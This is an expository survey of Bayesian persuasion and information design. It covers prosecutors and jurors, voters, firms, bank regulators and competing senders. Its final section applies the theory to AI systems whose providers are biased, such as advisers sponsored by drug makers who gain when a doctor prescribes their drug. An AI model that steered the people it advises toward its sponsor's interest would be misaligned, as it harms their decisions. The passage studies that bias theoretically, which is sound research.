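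A juror who is never decisive has no reason to vote for conviction if doing so would leave her worse off, for example by exposing her to blame for a mistake. *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studies voters who are personally worse off for supporting the sender's preferred action, some more than others. With such voters, the sender has to make votes decisive both when the action is right and when it is wrong.

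Suppose each juror gains 1 from convicting a guilty defendant, loses 1 from convicting an innocent one and gets 0 from an acquittal. Voting to convict costs the first juror nothing and the other two 1/3 each. The prosecutor can then use this scheme:

| Defendants per 100 | Jurors told to convict |
|---|---|
| 10 guilty | First and second |
| 10 guilty | First and third |
| 10 guilty | Second and third |
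| 10 innocent | First and second |
| 10 innocent | First and third |
| 50 innocent | None |

Every vote to convict is now decisive. The first juror receives the signal "convict" for equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, which is just enough to persuade a juror with no cost. The other two each receive it for 20 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones, so their average gain from convicting is 1/3, which exactly covers their cost. The jury convicts 50 defendants. With a public signal, at least one of the two jurors with a cost must vote to convict, which requires a posterior probability of guilt of 2/3, so the prosecutor gets at most 45 convictions.

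The first juror takes part in every wrongful conviction. Chan and colleagues find more generally that voters with lower costs are more likely to support the sender's action when it is the wrong choice. *Discriminatory Persuasion*, an earlier paper by three of them (Chan, Li and Wang 2015), describes an optimal signal with several winning coalitions, where a voter can't tell from her message which one she is in. Private communication raises the chance that the group adopts the action, but the 2018 paper finds that the sender can't make adoption certain if no voter would choose the action without being persuaded.

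*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) considers large elections in which strategic voters already have some private information. Extra information doesn't change the result if it is public or independent across voters given the state, but correlated private messages can reverse it.

Private schemes also depend on receivers not comparing messages. In the three-juror scheme, a single "innocent" message proves innocence. If the jurors talked before voting, they would convict only when all three had heard "guilty", which happens only when the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor would get 30 convictions, half of what the public signal gives him, and the jury would make no mistakes. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies signals that still work when private messages leak. It finds that when receivers' payoffs depend on each other's actions,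 guarding against leaks can reduce the sender's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Public persuasion of voters

Many senders can use only public signals. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, gives three reasons: reaching each receiver separately may be too expensive, receivers may share what they hear, and telling people different things may seem unfair. Even with only public signals, a sender trying to sway a vote can exploit disagreement among the voters.

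*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a public test of a policy, such as a pilot scheme, and wants the policy to pass whatever the test shows. The first example has three voters, three equally likely states and simple majority rule. In each state the policy gives one voter a payoff of 1.1 and the other two −1, and each voter is the winner in one state. With no test, everyone votes against the policy. With a test that fully reveals the state, the two losers vote it down. The politician instead runs a test that reveals only that one particular voter will not be the winner. The other two voters now expect a gain of 0.05 each and approve the policy. It always passes, although each voter's expected payoff before the test is −0.3.

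Sharp conflict between voters isn't necessary. Suppose three legislators get the following payoffs if a policy passes, and 0 if it doesn't:

| Legislator | Policy works (30%) | Fails mildly (20%) | Fails badly (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.8 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| C | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

If they knew the outcome, all three would pass it only when it worked, and they rank the outcomes the same way. C is easy to convince, so the politician needs to persuade only one of A and B. B is more tolerant of mild failures and A of bad ones, so he uses two favourable messages. One pools all the mild failures with two-thirds of the successes, and B and C approve. The other pools a tenth of the bad failures with the remaining successes, and A and C approve. The policy passes 55 percent of the time. A's expected payoff is −0.16 and B's is −0.10, so a majority would have been better off with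 no test. If the politician targeted only B, the policy would pass 52.5 percent of the time and B's expected payoff would be zero.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule the politician's influence never makes a majority of voters better off, and makes a majority strictly worse off whenever his test targets different winning coalitions. His best test has two stages. The first determines whether the policy passes. If the result is favourable, he runs the second, which determines which coalition passes it.

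A stricter voting rule can protect voters by forcing the politician to supply better evidence. If the three legislators must be unanimous, the best he can do is pool five-sixths of the mild failures with the successes. The policy passes about 47 percent of the time, A breaks even, and both B and C do better than under majority rule. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that every voter prefers unanimity to any other number of required votes when voters rank the states in the same order and would agree if they knew the state. With only the first condition, a majority still prefers any supermajority rule to a simple majority, provided a majority would reject the proposal without the test.

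In the example, unanimity works like letting A decide alone, because A's demands are the hardest to meet. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a committee whose members can also gather information at a cost while a lobbyist tries to get a policy enacted. Making the most demanding member a dictator is more likely to enact a good policy, and less likely to enact a bad one, than any other voting mechanism.

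### Which problem is easier to compute

The sender can recommend action to any of 2ⁿ groups of n receivers, so with 30 receivers the linear program has more than a billion unknowns per state. Dughmi and Xu show that with private signals the sender can often solve the program without writing it out. The dual problem assigns each receiver a weight in each state, and checking the weights means finding the group that maximizes the sender's payoff minus the total weight of its members. The best private signal can be computed in polynomial time if and only if this search can be done in polynomial time. Both are possible for supermodular payoffs and for payoffs that depend only on how many receivers act. For submodular payoffs, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within a small additive error of 63 percent of the best payoff, and guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard.

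With two states, the sender can get the 63 percent without any search. He sets each receiver's chance of hearing "act" as high as obedience allows and draws the recommendations independently. He doesn't need to know his own payoffs, as long as they are submodular and he always prefers more receivers to act. In the example with nine investors, this method produces at least one investment 69 percent of the time. With many states, a rule that ignores the sender's payoffs can do much worse.

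Good public signals are harder to compute than good private ones. If the sender wants as many receivers as possible to act, he can design private signals by solving a separate problem for each receiver. Dughmi and Xu prove that with public signals, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the best payoff. Their proof uses a network in which each point is both a receiver and a possible state. A receiver gains from acting if the state is her own point, loses twice as much if it is a neighbouring point, and loses a little otherwise. After any public message, no two neighbours both want to act, so a good public signal has to divide the network into large groups of points with no links inside them. Finding such groups is a classic hard problem.

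Their construction needs as many states as receivers. Xu shows that the difficulty disappears when the number of states is fixed, apart from degenerate cases where many receivers are indifferent at once. With two states, each receiver changes her action at one belief at most, so 20 receivers divide the line of beliefs into at most 21 segments, and the sender has to consider only 21 patterns of action instead of about a million. This works for any sender's payoff, while private persuasion can be hard even with two states if that payoff is submodular. Either public or private persuasion can therefore be the harder problem. Public signals are hard because one message has to suit many receivers, but this restriction also leaves few possible outcomes when there are few states.

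Xu also relaxes obedience slightly, as Dughmi and Xu did for a single receiver. A polynomial-time algorithm can then get close to the best public payoff, for any fixed margin of error, if the sender's payoff is submodular, never falls when more receivers act and doesn't depend on the state. No such algorithm exists for private signals unless P = NP. The results on public signals also apply to one receiver who makes several yes-or-no decisions after a single message. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a person advised by an AI system this way.

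Computation gets even harder when receivers affect each other's payoffs. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) cites Rubinstein's proof of this for a public signal to just two receivers in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. If a standard conjecture about hard search problems holds, finding even a nearly optimal signal takes more than polynomial time in the size of the game.

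## Receivers who play a game: Bayes correlated equilibrium

Unlike the lone judge, each juror who asked whether her vote mattered needed to know how the others would vote, so she cared about what the prosecutor had told them as well as what he had told her. Depositors in a shaky bank also need to know what the others will do, because a bank that could survive may fail if enough of them withdraw.

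Suppose a firm gains 0.5 from an investment if the market turns out good and loses 1 if it turns out bad. It gains another 0.1 if a second firm invests. If it puts the chance of a good market at 0.62, it expects to lose 0.07 by investing alone and to gain 0.03 if the second firm is certain to invest too. It therefore invests only if it thinks the chance that the other will invest is at least 0.7. Two firms with the same belief about the market can make different choices because they differ in how likely they think the other is to invest.

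The second firm's action depends on what it has heard and on what it thinks the first firm has heard. A full account of a player's information therefore includes her belief about the state, her belief about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. The concave closure is a function of one belief, so it doesn't apply directly. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva have extended it to these hierarchies of beliefs, but the result is much harder to use. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris avoid the hierarchies by looking at what the players do instead of what they believe.

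### The base game and the obedience conditions

In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) split a game with uncertainty into two parts. The *base game* consists of the players, their possible actions, their payoffs and the prior. The information structure describes what each player learns before she acts. A sender takes the base game as given and adds to what the players know.

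A *decision rule* σ gives, for each state ω, the probability σ(a | ω) of each combination of actions a, with one action for each player. We can think of a mediator who knows the state, draws a combination from the rule and privately tells each player her own part of it. Write aᵢ for player i's action and a₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The rule satisfies *obedience* if

Σ μ₀(ω) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

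for every player i, every action aᵢ the mediator may recommend to her and every alternative bᵢ. The sum runs over the states and over the other players' actions. The condition works as it does for a single receiver, except that a recommendation now also tells the player something about what the others will do.

A decision rule that satisfies every player's obedience conditions is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. If the players have their own information, the rule can depend on that too, and each player must want to obey given both the recommendation and what she already knew. When there is only one possible state, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator can then reveal only what he is recommending to the others.

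Forges had already catalogued several ways to extend Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games with uncertainty. In most of that literature, the mediator could only pass on what the players jointly knew. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) allow the mediator to know a state that no player knows. They concede that this seems contrived if the aim is to define an equilibrium concept from scratch, but defend it because it gives the whole set of outcomes that information can produce.

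### Why obedience is enough

They prove that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a *Bayes Nash equilibrium* when the players receive extra information of any kind. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, each player does the best she can with her own information, given how the others respond to theirs.

One direction of the proof starts from an obedient decision rule. The sender can use the mediator's recommendations as his signal. By the definition of obedience, a player who expects the others to follow their recommendations can't gain by ignoring hers. Following the recommendations is therefore an equilibrium, and it produces the rule.

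Conversely, any signal and any equilibrium of the game that follows together determine how often the players take each combination of actions in each state. These frequencies form a decision rule, which is obedient for the same reason that the prosecutor could merge every outcome leading to a conviction into the single message "convict".

The theorem lets the sender work in two steps. Bergemann and Morris (2016) recommend this approach for one receiver as well as for many in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*. The sender first finds the set of obedient rules and picks the one he likes best, which is again a linear program. He then sends each player her recommended action as a private message. He never has to consider the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. With two players, two actions each and two states, the program has only eight unknowns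 and four obedience conditions.

### Two firms deciding whether to invest

In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) apply the method to a government that wants two firms to invest. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing pays a firm 0.5 in a good market and −1 in a bad one, plus e if both firms invest. A firm that doesn't invest gets 0. The government wants to maximise the expected number of firms that invest, and it doesn't care whether they invest in the same cases.

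The two firms are alike, so the government loses nothing by treating them alike. Let p be the probability that each firm invests in a bad market and r the probability that both do. The best rule always has both firms invest in a good market, so a firm that hears "invest" is willing to do so if

0.5 − p + e(1 + r) ≥ 0

The 0.5 is the firm's gain in a good market, p is its expected loss in a bad market, and e(1 + r) is the total effect, across both markets, of the other firm joining it.

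If e is 0, the firms don't affect each other, and p can be at most 0.5. If e is 0.1, each firm would like the other to invest too. A higher r relaxes the condition, so the government makes the two firms invest in exactly the same cases. Then r equals p, which gives p = 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. If e is −0.1, perhaps because the firms would compete for the same customers, a higher r tightens the condition, so the government makes sure the firms never invest together in a bad market. Then r is 0, which gives p = 0.4.

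| e | Both invest in a bad market | Exactly one invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When e is 0.1, the government can make a public announcement, since the firms always hear the same thing. When e is −0.1, it needs private messages, and a firm that hears "invest" knows neither whether the market is good nor whether the other firm has heard the same. The wrong choice reduces investment. With e at 0.1, if the government drew the two firms' messages independently in a bad market, it could get each firm to invest there at most 64 percent of the time. With e at −0.1, a public announcement would lower p from 40 to 36 percent.

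The prosecutor correlated the jurors' messages because he needed two votes in the same case. This government correlates the firms' actions only because that makes the firms easier to persuade. Bergemann and Morris call the first motive intrinsic and the second instrumental. A government that wanted *at least one* firm to invest would have an intrinsic motive, and with e at 0.1 it could succeed every time. It would recommend investment to both firms in a good market and to one of them, chosen at random, in a bad market. A firm that hears "invest" thinks the chance of a good market is 2/3 and expects to gain about 0.07 from investing. The public announcement that is best for the original government results in neither firm investing in one case in six.

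Bergemann and Morris find both considerations in a market where many firms choose how much to produce without knowing the level of demand. Each firm wants to know demand, but it also wants to produce more when the others produce less. Earlier work had concluded that such firms should never share what they know. Bergemann and Morris allow for richer kinds of information and find that the best policy for the firms' joint profit can lie between sharing nothing and sharing everything. For some parameter values, each firm should receive its own noisy estimate of demand, with errors independent across firms.

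### A well-meaning sender who hides information

More information can hurt the players in a game, and a sender who shares their aims may withhold some of it, neither of which happens with a single receiver. Suppose that e is 0.1 and each firm also gains 2 whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself, perhaps because the other is building a road that both can use. This extra payoff doesn't change either firm's decision, because neither controls what the other does.

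If both firms learn the state, they invest only in a good market, and each expects a payoff of 1.3. If the government uses the signal that leads both to invest in two-thirds of bad markets also, each expects about 1.67. In a bad market, each firm loses 0.9 from its own investment and gains 2 from the other's, so both prefer that the government withhold some information. Bergemann and Morris use spillovers like this to show that a benevolent sender may need to hide some information when the receivers' individual decisions don't serve their joint interest.

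In a game, more information lets players match their actions to the facts more closely, but it gives each player more ways to profit by departing from a plan that would be good for the group. Which effect is larger depends on the game, so there is no general ranking of information structures by their value to the players.

The sender's power does have a clear ranking. He can achieve at least as much when the players know less, because he can give them any information they lack and their obedience conditions are looser. Take a single firm that gets 0.5 or −1 as before, and suppose it has a forecast of the market that is right with probability q. If the government knows the forecast and can tailor its recommendation to it, it can get the firm to invest in a bad market at most half the time when q is 0.6. The limit is the same with no forecast, because a forecast this weak wouldn't change the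 firm's decision by itself. The limit falls to 30 percent at q = 0.8, 15 percent at 0.9, and zero at 1.

With one player, "more information" has Blackwell's meaning here. For several players, Bergemann and Morris define an order called *individual sufficiency*. One information structure is individually sufficient for another if the two can be combined so that, once each player has her message from the first, her message from the second would tell her nothing more about the state or about the others' messages in the second. They prove that one structure leaves a smaller set of Bayes correlated equilibria than another in every game exactly when the first is individually sufficient for the second. The order compares what each player knows by herself, and it neither implies nor is implied by the comparison of everyone's pooled messages.

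### Predictions when nobody knows what the players know

The theorem is useful even where there is no sender. An economist who studies a market usually knows something about the firms' costs and the customers' demand, but can't see what each firm believes. The standard practice is to assume a particular information structure and work out the equilibrium, but the result can be very sensitive to that assumption. Since the Bayes correlated equilibria cover every information structure, anything true of all of them is a prediction that holds whatever the players know. Bergemann and Morris call such predictions *robust*.

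The two-firm game gives a simple testable prediction. Suppose an outsider knows that e is 0.1 but doesn't know what the firms know about the market or each other. The probability that both firms invest can't exceed the probability that a given firm does, so obedience implies that each firm invests at least 1.5 times as often in good markets as in bad ones. If the data show a smaller ratio, the outsider has the payoffs wrong or the firms aren't optimising.

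Sometimes the robust prediction is that almost any outcome is possible. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) studied a monopolist who may know something about his customers and can charge different groups different prices. Bergemann and Morris illustrate the result with an example in which equal numbers of customers value a product at 1, 2 and 3, and production costs nothing. A seller who knows nothing about individual customers charges everyone 2, earning an average of 4/3 per customer and leaving customers an average gain of 1/3.

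Suppose he can instead divide them into three groups:

| Share of all customers | Value the product at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Prices that maximise his profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In each group he is indifferent between the prices listed, and his average profit is 4/3 whichever he chooses. If he charges the lowest price, everyone buys and the customers' gain doubles to 2/3. If he charges the highest, they gain nothing. A seller who knows every customer's valuation charges each customer that amount and takes the whole surplus of 2. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris prove that any combination of profit and customers' gain can result from some division of the customers, as long as profit is at least 4/3, the customers don't lose and the total is at most 2. An economist who doesn't know how much the seller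 knows therefore can't say whether price discrimination will help customers or hurt them.

In other settings the limits are informative. Suppose each producer in an economy sets output equal to its best estimate of its own productivity, which is the sum of a shock common to everyone and a shock of its own. Both shocks are normally distributed with variance 1. If producers know their productivity exactly, their individual shocks cancel out on average, and average output has variance 1. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015) found that the variance can be higher if producers observe only a mixture of the two shocks that gives extra weight to the common one, because they can't tell the shocks apart and overreact to the common one. The variance can reach about 1.46, and no symmetric, normally distributed information can raise it further. Nobody in the economy wants to maximise this variance, so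 the sender here is a device for calculating the limit. Economists similarly calculate the best possible trading rules for bargainers even when no one could enforce any rules.

Researchers can also use the method to infer payoffs from observed behaviour. Bergemann and Morris study a family of games where each player's best action is a linear function of the expected state and the expected average action. They find that an observer who has data only on states and actions, and makes no assumption about the players' information, can't tell whether the players want to match one another's actions or do the opposite.

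*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) finds that when players have to pay for their information, the possible outcomes must satisfy both obedience and a second condition, *separation*. If two recommendations lead a player to different beliefs, no single action can be best under both, because the player wouldn't have paid to tell them apart. The government's best rule in the two-firm game fails this test because a firm told "invest" is exactly indifferent, so staying out is a best action after either message. But if the firms invested in slightly less than two-thirds of bad markets, each would strictly prefer to follow both messages. Separation therefore has almost no effect here on how often the firms might invest.

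### When the players choose the wrong equilibrium

By the theorem, an obedient rule is an equilibrium of the game that the sender creates, but the game may have others. In the two-firm game with e at 0.1, the best public announcement leaves both firms believing that the chance of a good market is 0.6. Investing is then just worthwhile for a firm that expects the other to invest, but it has an expected payoff of −0.1 for a firm that expects the other to stay out, so both staying out is also an equilibrium. The government gets its two-thirds only if the firms settle on the equilibrium it prefers. Assuming that they do can matter a great deal, whereas with one receiver the same assumption amounts to breaking ties in the sender's favour and usually matters little.

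Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared in 2020, formalised the opposite assumption for players who have no information of their own. The sender picks the signal that does best for him when the players respond with the equilibrium that is worst for him. The usual simplification, in which each message recommends an action, no longer works. A recommendation to invest has little effect if the firms can agree to ignore it, so the sender may need more messages than there are actions, and he has to consider what each player believes about the others.

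The cost in the two-firm game can be calculated directly. To be sure of investment after a public announcement, the government must make investing worthwhile for a firm that expects to be alone. This limits it to just under half of bad markets, down from two-thirds. It can do better by treating the firms differently:

- Firm A hears "invest" in every good market and in just under 50 percent of bad ones. It invests even if it expects firm B to stay out.
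- Firm B hears "invest" in every good market and in just under 65 percent of bad ones, including all those in which A does. It knows that A will invest, and that is enough to bring it in.

In the only equilibrium, the firms now invest in an average of 57.5 percent of bad markets. A public announcement was the government's best choice when it could rely on the firms to coordinate. Because it can't do so here, it does better with private messages that give one firm a reason to move first and the other a reason to follow.

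No signal can guarantee much more. The messages that lead a firm to invest in the worst equilibrium can be found in rounds. The first round lists the messages after which a firm would invest even if the other did not, and each later round adds those after which it would invest if the other invested after the messages already listed. Whenever both firms invest, at most one of them can have counted on the other, so the bonus of 0.1 helps to persuade only one of them. The two firms' gains therefore add up to at most 1.1 in a good market, and their losses add up to at least 1.9 when both invest in a bad market. The average rate of investment in bad markets is then at most 1.1/1.9, about 58 percent. This is roughly nine percentage points below the 67 percent the government could achieve if it did not have to plan for the worst equilibrium.

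The loss is far larger when the players depend on each other more. Bergemann and Morris adapt an example from the literature on how small doubts can upset an equilibrium. The market is good with probability 0.1, and firm 1 knows whether it is. If both firms invest, each gets 0.5 in either kind of market. A firm that invests alone loses 1, except that firm 1 gets 0.5 in a good market whatever firm 2 does. The government wants at least one firm to invest. If it can choose the equilibrium, it gives the firms no further information and both always invest. In the worst equilibrium with no further information, firm 1 invests only in good markets, 10 percent of the time.

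The government can raise this to nearly 20 percent with a chain of messages. Call the good market case 1. The government divides part of the bad market into further cases. Case 2 has probability 0.05, case 3 has probability 0.025, and so on, with the probability halving each time. Firm 1 learns whether the market is in case 1, in case 2 or 3, in case 4 or 5, and so on, while firm 2 learns whether it is in case 1 or 2, in case 3 or 4, and so on. If the market is in none of these cases, both firms learn that.

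Firm 1 invests in case 1 whatever firm 2 does. When firm 2 hears "1 or 2", it gives probability 2/3 to case 1, where firm 1 invests, and this is just enough for firm 2 to invest. When firm 1 hears "2 or 3", it gives probability 2/3 to case 2, where firm 2 invests, so firm 1 invests as well. The same reasoning applies to each later message, and if the probabilities decline slightly faster, each firm strictly prefers to invest. From case 3 onwards both firms know that the market is bad, but they still invest because each thinks it likely enough that the other will.

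The cases in the chain add up to 20 percent, the most any signal can achieve, as Bergemann and Morris show. A public announcement achieves only 15 percent. A government that assumed the receivers would play its favourite equilibrium would have expected 100 percent.

This weakness matters much more to a sender than to an economist who wants robust predictions. The set of Bayes correlated equilibria includes bad outcomes as well as good ones, so a limit that holds for the whole set is valid whichever equilibrium the players choose. But a sender needs to know which equilibrium he will get. Inostroza and Pavan (2017) therefore make the pessimistic assumption in their study of bank stress tests, where a regulator wants to prevent a run. If the regulator could choose the equilibrium, it could simply publish the bank's true condition and count on depositors to stay whenever the bank could survive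 with their support.

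## Several senders in competition

In the examples so far, one sender has decided everything the receivers learn. Now suppose a defence lawyer joins the prosecutor in the courtroom example. His payoff is 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction, and he can order any investigation he likes. The two lawyers choose their investigations at the same time, before anyone knows whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge sees all the results. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge still convicts if she puts that probability at 0.5 or more after seeing the results.

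Each lawyer can add to what the other reveals but can't take anything away. Suppose the prosecutor runs the investigation that was best for him as the only sender, which leaves the judge with a belief of 0.5 that each of 60 defendants in 100 is guilty. The defence lawyer can order a further test that proves the guilt of 10 of them. The other 50 include 20 guilty people, so the judge's belief about them falls to 0.4 and she acquits them. Convictions drop from 60 to 10. The prosecutor would then want a test that proves the innocence of 10 of those 50, which would return the judge's belief about the other 40 to 0.5 and raise convictions to 50.

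As long as the judge is uncertain about any defendant, one of the lawyers has a reason to order another test. If her belief that the defendant is guilty is above 0 and below 0.5, the prosecutor gains by splitting it into 0 and 0.5. If it is at least 0.5 but below 1, the defence lawyer gains by splitting it into 1 and a belief just below 0.5. In equilibrium the judge therefore learns the truth about everyone and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

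Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study senders who can each choose any signal. They show that a set of posteriors that averages to the prior is an equilibrium outcome exactly when every sender's payoff equals its own concave closure at each of those posteriors. The prosecutor's payoff equals its closure at 0 and from 0.5 to 1, and the defence lawyer's does below 0.5 and at 1. Both conditions hold only at 0 and 1, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome.

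A second prosecutor would make much less difference than a defence lawyer. Each prosecutor's payoff equals its concave closure at the same beliefs, so the outcome with 60 convictions is still an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither prosecutor can hide what the other reveals, although both dislike it.

### When competition reveals less

Competition can also lead senders to withhold information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) describes two drug companies, each of which chooses whether to reveal which consumers its drug works for. Each drug works for a given consumer with probability 0.2. Half the consumers always buy the drug that seems more likely to work, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working is above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of consumers who buy from each company.

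| | B says nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A says nothing | A 25, B 25 | A 40, B 20 |
| A reveals | A 20, B 40 | A 34, B 34 |

Whatever company B does, company A sells more by revealing nothing, because revealing that its drug doesn't work for someone sends that person to B. The same is true for B, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both reveal everything and each would sell to 34 percent of consumers.

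The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then want to expose the other's failures, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a set of available signals *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever the others do, each sender alone can bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for senders never to reveal strictly less when competing than when colluding, whatever their preferences.

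The sufficiency half has a short proof. Suppose an equilibrium revealed strictly less than the collusive outcome, the one the senders would choose together to maximise their total payoff. Under the condition, any sender could produce the collusive outcome by changing only its own signal. None does so in equilibrium, so each must be at least as well off as under collusion, and their total payoff must be at least as high. This contradicts Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumption that only one outcome maximises the total. The result shows only that the equilibrium is not strictly less informative than the collusive outcome, since Blackwell's order may not rank the two.

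The condition isn't necessary in every market. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies identical senders who each disclose the quality of their own proposal to a receiver who will pick one. Each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and disclosure becomes complete in the limit.

### Why correlation and timing matter

To be able to produce any outcome more informative than the other senders' signals alone, a sender usually needs to make his signal depend on their results. Suppose that after one firm's trial, a regulator believes that each drug in one half of all drugs is safe with probability 0.4, and each drug in the other half with probability 0.8. A second sender wants to split the belief of 0.4 into 0 and 0.5 without changing the belief of 0.8. He can do this by ordering a follow-up test only for the drugs that did badly in the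 first trial. If his test must be independent of the first trial, it covers every drug. Exposing a third of the unsafe drugs would produce the split he wants, but it would also expose one in 15 of the drugs at 0.8. If he wants those drugs approved, he may prefer to do nothing.

Li and Norman (2018) used counterexamples in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* to show that adding a sender can reduce the information revealed if signals can't be correlated, if senders move one after another, or if they randomize their choice of signals.

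Timing matters in the example of the regulator who rejects a drug when the probability that it is safe is below 0.5, grants restricted approval from 0.5 and full approval from 0.8. Suppose the prior probability is 0.3. A chain of specialist clinics gets 1 from restricted approval, which would make it the only seller, 0 from rejection and −1 from full approval. On its own, it would run a trial that leads to restricted approval 60 percent of the time. Suppose there is also a campaign group that objects only to the clinics' special position, so it gets 0 from restricted approval and 1 from either other decision. If the group can order more tests after seeing the clinics' trial, it will turn every restricted approval into a rejection or a full approval. The clinics can then do no better than to run no trial. Without a trial the regulator rejects the drug, which already gives the group its highest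 payoff, so the group has no reason to order tests and the regulator learns nothing. If the clinics and the group instead moved at the same time and could choose any signals, full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compares one sender with two who move in turn, using a laboratory experiment. When senders' interests are directly opposed and the receiver's best action is different in each state, as in the courtroom, full disclosure is the only equilibrium even if the senders' signals are independent, provided they have enough messages.

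### Finding an equilibrium

*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to compute what competing senders will do when they move at the same time and their signals are independent given the state. A linear program solves the problem for one sender, but with two, finding a sender's best response to the other's signal is NP-hard, even approximately. Each message from the rival leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the responding sender must design a single signal for what are in effect many receivers with different priors. Hossain and colleagues prove the hardness by reduction from a similar problem, public persuasion of many receivers.

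If the receiver has a unique best action in every state, there is an equilibrium in which she learns that action, and each sender can have fewer messages than there are states. Suppose there are four states, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three senders with two messages each. One sender reports the first digit, another the second, and the third whether the digits are equal. Any two reports identify the state, so no sender can conceal it alone. In general, with n senders, it is enough for each to have as many messages as the (n − 1)th root of the number of states.

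The full-disclosure equilibrium is good for the receiver but may be bad for the senders, who may reach a different one. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the senders' payoffs in 1,250 randomly generated games, then searched for *local* equilibria, where no sender gains from a small change to their signal. The ones they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full disclosure did. A sender might still gain from a larger change, so these may not be true equilibria, but they suggest that competing senders need not tell the receiver everything. When the receiver has tied best actions in some state, finding any equilibrium can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, a problem with no known fast method.

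### Competing AI systems

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a person who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals exactly. The systems' providers simultaneously commit to *conversation rules*. Each rule fixes how a system responds at every point in a conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights when it releases it. The person knows the rules, talks to each system privately over several rounds, and then acts. The systems all have the same private evidence, and she may have private evidence of her own. Each provider's payoff depends only on her action and the state.

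The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs Uᵢ is close to the person's payoff u. Formally, there are weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε for every action a and state ω

The set of all such weighted averages is called the *convex hull* of the providers' payoffs, and ε measures how far outside it the person's payoff lies. ε can be small even if no single provider's payoff is close to hers. Suppose a doctor consults four systems, each sponsored by the maker of one of the four available drugs. Each system's payoff is the doctor's own plus a bonus of 0.2 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. The simple average of the four payoffs is then the doctor's payoff plus 0.05, whichever drug she prescribes. The constant removes the 0.05, so ε is zero although every system is biased.

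Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the person gets at least as much utility as she would from a single perfectly aligned system, minus 2ε. The result requires that an aligned system could lead her to the best action given her evidence and the systems' combined.

The proof resembles the one about collusion. Take any equilibrium and suppose one provider switches to the rule an aligned system would use. The person then learns her best action and takes it, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches. No provider gains from switching in equilibrium, so the providers' average payoff, weighted by wᵢ, is no higher in the aligned outcome than in the equilibrium. Apart from the constant, this average differs from the person's own payoff by at most ε. The aligned outcome can therefore be better for her by at most 2ε, with one ε for each side of the comparison.

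The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the courtroom with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, no weighted average of the lawyers' payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty, while the judge's payoff depends almost entirely on it. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, so the theorem gives the judge no guarantee, even though she fully learns whether the defendant is guilty.

Consulting several biased systems isn't enough if the providers ignore one another. In an example by Collina and colleagues, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Her payoff is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. If each lawyer designs his signal as if he were the only one, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because she would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all of the innocent and half of the guilty acquitted.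 The judge then gets 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer, whereas in equilibrium she gets 2.

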